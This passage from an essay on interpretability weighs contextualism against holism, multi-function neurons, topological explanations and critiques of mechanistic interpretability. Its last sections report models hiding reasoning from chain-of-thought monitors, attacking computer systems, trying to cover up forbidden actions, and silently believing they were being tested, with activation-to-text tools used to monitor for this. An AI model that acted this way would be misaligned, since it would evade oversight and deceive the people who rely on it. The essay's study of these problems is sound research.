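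Burnston answers Rathkopf with a study of memory. People drove a virtual passenger from shop to shop, then answered questions about either which shops were close together or which they had visited first. Many of the same areas synchronised in both cases, but at 1 to 4 cycles per second for questions about distance and 7 to 10 for questions about order. Betweenness centrality was highest in the medial temporal lobe for both kinds of question, while prefrontal areas were more central for order and parietal areas for distance. The researchers used these results to propose what different areas contribute, so a global property of the network helped them to decompose it.

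Most of this evidence is correlational, but some experimenters have intervened on the rhythms. When one group disrupted synchrony between the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex in mice, the mice became worse at forming memories.

### Whether contextualism could turn out to be false

If contexts can be arbitrarily narrow, contextualism is true of every system. In the earlier example of ten on-off components, each component depends on all the others. If every state of the other nine counts as a separate context, each component has a definite function in each of 512 contexts, namely to be on or off. This description is only a table of observations, which even a committed holist could accept.

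Burnston avoids this by asking researchers to find out which changes of context alter a part's function and which don't. MT responds to depth whether or not an object is moving, so researchers can predict how it will respond to the depth of an object moving in a way they haven't tested. Such a prediction could turn out to be wrong. The cortex could also have failed to meet his requirement that areas differ. Some earlier neuroscientists thought the whole cortex was "equipotential", with no area specialised for any particular job, and if they had been right, researchers could not have decomposed it into areas with different functions.

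A third possibility is that the context needed for an explanation keeps growing. To explain why one part has its present function, we may have to cite a second part, whose own function depends on a third, and so on until the explanation includes the entire system and its history. Burnston accepts that some systems could be like this, but suggests that the brain may avoid it because certain changes in rhythm reset an area between tasks, or because a few highly connected areas select which network is active. He admits that both ideas need more work.

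Contextualists can therefore make a claim worth testing, that a manageable number of contexts is enough to predict what the parts of a given system will do in new cases. "Manageable" is vague, but 512 contexts for ten components is clearly too many. Holists could still be right about a particular behaviour, but they would have to show that no manageable set of contexts predicts it, not just that the system is complex.

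The motor cortex experiment supports contextualism less strongly than the evidence about MT, where we at least know what information the cells carry. The experimenters chose the two tasks, and naming the cells' functions after those tasks is a little like calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor". The cells clearly behaved differently in the two tasks, but this doesn't show what they contributed to either. They might have been doing the same thing at a more abstract level.

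### Neurons with several jobs

An artificial neuron is simpler than a cell in MT. Its weights determine how its output depends on its inputs, and no background rhythm changes this. In a mathematical sense, every neuron in a trained network has one intrinsic function. But what its activation indicates and how later neurons use it can vary with context.

The most famous example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Suppose that such a neuron has activation n, and that two others respond to fur (f) and to metal (m). Later neurons could then compute

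cat = max(0, n + f − 1)

car = max(0, n + m − 1)

If n and f are 1 and m is 0, the "cat" neuron is active and the "car" neuron isn't. If n and m are 1 and f is 0, the reverse is true. The fur and metal neurons determine which function the shared neuron has in each context, much as the background rhythm does in the brain. One drawback is that a cat's face next to a metal bin would also activate the "car" neuron.

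Researchers now dispute how common such neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent are easy to interpret in a network of the same size, trained on the same data, with some ordinary improvements to the architecture.

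Tigges, Kowal and colleagues work at Goodfire, the same interpretability company as Cammarata. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), they studied neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". This is close to what Burnston recommends, because a mode is a job that a neuron does in some contexts. For instance, one neuron usually relates to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. If this is right, atomism is nearly true of most neurons in this model.

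Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons matter mainly when they are strongly active. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations on each pass increased the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could judge with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, a model used a neuron's description to simulate its strong activations token by token, and the simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

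These results are impressive for units that many researchers had given up on. But the average loss can be small even when the loss on unusual inputs is large, and the evidence about modes comes from a single language model. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but points out that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to leading companies' models, because their architectures are secret.

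### Heads that work on several tasks

Attention heads can also contribute to more than one task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John in a larger version of GPT-2. They compared it with the circuit for a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them. About 78 per cent of the heads in the circuits were the same. The model answered 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly. When the researchers adjusted four heads in the middle layers so that the circuit worked more as it does in the Mary and John task, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent.

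A head can be useful for two tasks without having two functions. If it copies whatever word it attends to, it does the same thing whether the word is a name or a colour. The successful repair is good evidence that much of the circuit has the same function in both tasks, because the researchers could use what they knew about one task to predict what would help with the other.

The same distinction applies to brains. Burnston cites a review of brain-imaging studies in which the average area of the cortex was involved in at least nine types of task. By itself, this doesn't show that the average area has nine functions, since nine tasks could all need the same operation.

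### Explaining by the pattern of connections

Even if a network has parts with stable functions, we may be able to answer some questions about it without referring to them. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler explained why nobody could take a walk through Königsberg that crossed each of its seven bridges exactly once. Apart from the places where the walk starts and ends, each area of land must have an even number of bridges, because the walker has to leave by a new bridge after every arrival. Königsberg had four areas of land, all with an odd number of bridges. This explanation doesn't depend on what the bridges were made of or how the walker moves.

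Philosophers call this a topological explanation. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, applies the idea to AI using an account by the philosopher Daniel Kostić. According to Kostić, a's being F topologically explains why b is G if and only if:

1. a is F, where F is a topological property;
2. b is G, where G is an empirical property;
3. if a had had a different topological property, b would have had a different empirical property; and
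4. a's being F answers the question of why b is G.

The Königsberg explanation meets the third condition, because removing any one bridge would have made the walk possible. This condition rules out mere correlations, and explanations of neural networks fail it most often.

Rabiza's most clearly successful example comes from Chris Olah. A network has to separate two classes of numbers: class A, from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B, on either side of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. The network's hidden units use a function that always rises as its input rises. A single unit therefore keeps the numbers in order or reverses them, so A stays in the middle and no single cut-off separates it from B. With two units, one can switch on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and a number belongs to A if only the first is on. No amount of training could make the one-unit network succeed, because it has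 too few units.

Rabiza generalises that data with n dimensions require n + 1 hidden units. This is plausible when one class surrounds the other, but it isn't true of all data. For example, one unit is enough to separate negative numbers from positive numbers.

The explanation is good, but it still needs parts, because it also relies on what the units do. A unit that squared its input could separate the two classes by itself, since it would turn class A into numbers no higher than 1/9 and class B into numbers no lower than 4/9. Rabiza mentions the restriction on the units and accepts that the example combines topological and mechanistic elements.

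The table shows some of Rabiza's other examples and how well each meets the third condition.

| Topological property | What it might explain | Evidence that changing one would change the other |
|---|---|---|
| A person's links to a group of friends who play ball games | Why a model predicts that the person will play basketball | Later methods delete links and run the model again |
| Scattered, overlapping clusters of documents | Why a model confuses posts about atheism with posts about religion | None, because nobody changed the clusters |
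| A mixture of short and long paths in a network's wiring | Why some networks recognise handwritten digits better | A correlation across 10,000 networks, and general knowledge about how signals travel |
| A loop formed by the filters in the first layer | Why some image classifiers do better on new kinds of images | Building in the loop helped, but nobody removed it from a trained network |
| Lasting "holes" in the pattern of correlations between neurons | Why some networks do worse on new data than on their training data | A correlation good enough to predict accuracy with errors of 4.6 to 8.45 per cent |

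Rabiza calls the weaker cases "candidate explanations". They are hard to strengthen because an experimenter who changes a global property usually changes many other things too.

The loop in the fourth row shows how closely topology and mechanism can be related. Each filter detects edges at a certain angle, and together the filters cover every angle, so gradually rotating the edge leads back to the first filter. Researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The networks did much better when their first layer contained an ideal loop of filters than when its filters were random or developed freely during training. A mechanist would say that a network benefits from having edge detectors for every angle. On this description, the loop is the organisation of the parts, which mechanists have always included in their explanations.

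Rabiza maintains that in such cases the topology still "does the explanatory work". That may be true if the question is why one network generalises better than another. But most of these examples concern a model's overall accuracy, and none explains how a network computes an answer step by step. Rabiza recommends topology partly because large networks often seem impossible to decompose, with each component depending on many others. Burnston rejects this inference from complexity, and it needs support from evidence about particular networks.

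### A case against mechanistic interpretability

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar argument against the whole field in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists rarely explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. They argue that AI models are also complex systems, with countless weak connections between huge numbers of components, so researchers should start from higher-level properties. They favour *representation engineering*, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest.

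Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels, so researchers needn't start with the smallest parts. A meteorologist who explains a storm by a mass of warm air rising over a mass of cold air is describing parts and what they do, even though each mass contains a vast number of molecules. A pattern across many neurons could be a part in the same way. But the existence of mechanisms at many levels doesn't show that a network's mechanisms are simple enough to understand at any of them.

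Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a short explanation can capture how a leading model behaves. The model's weights take up terabytes, at least a billion times more than a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, a far smaller model could probably reproduce it. A short explanation will also leave out unusual cases, which are often where the dangers are.

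This is a strong argument against expecting a short account of everything a model does, but a weaker one against explaining how it does particular things. A paragraph can explain how a dictionary is arranged, though it couldn't replace the dictionary. Similarly, a few sentences explain the 50,000 weights of the curve circuit. Unusual cases remain a worry, because someone who knows how a dictionary is arranged still can't tell which entries contain mistakes.

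The claim about countless weak connections can be tested experimentally. If Qwen's behaviour depended mainly on very many weak contributions, removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of its neurons' activations should have done far more damage than it did. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep working after losing entire layers, and infer that individual components reveal little. But the work on self-repair suggests that at least some of this resilience follows rules simple enough to state.

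Their remaining argument is that the field has a poor record. In a 2020 study, some saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random values, so the maps can't have shown much about what the model had learned. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and Google DeepMind gave them lower priority in 2025. By 2023, DeepMind researchers had spent months identifying components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

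Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent", which is too harsh, because the accounts of curve detectors and induction heads have survived direct tests. But contextualists should take the failure in Chinchilla seriously. If a part's function changes whenever a question is reworded, researchers will have to account for too many contexts for the decomposition to be useful.

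### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

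Many of Lindsey's reasons concern what safety researchers need now. These researchers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These would be good reasons to change priorities even if every network divided neatly into parts.

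Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain. This is relevant to the philosophical question but doesn't settle it, because a network could be hard to explain completely either because it has no separable parts or because it has millions of them. Holists need evidence that descriptions of parts' functions keep failing in new cases, however researchers choose the parts and the contexts. Tigges and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite about neurons three weeks earlier.

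Translating activations into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Reconstruction works only if the description carries information about the vector, but the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed cases in which the model believed that it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitoring deployed models, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

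A description such as "the model believes this is a test" doesn't name any parts or explain how the model reached that state, so it isn't yet a mechanistic explanation, though it could become part of one. If researchers changed the state and the model then behaved differently, they would have found something inside the model that affects its behaviour, and could then study what produces it and what uses it. Lindsey says the team is also studying models' cognition "at different levels of abstraction", which is compatible with looking for mechanisms made of larger parts.
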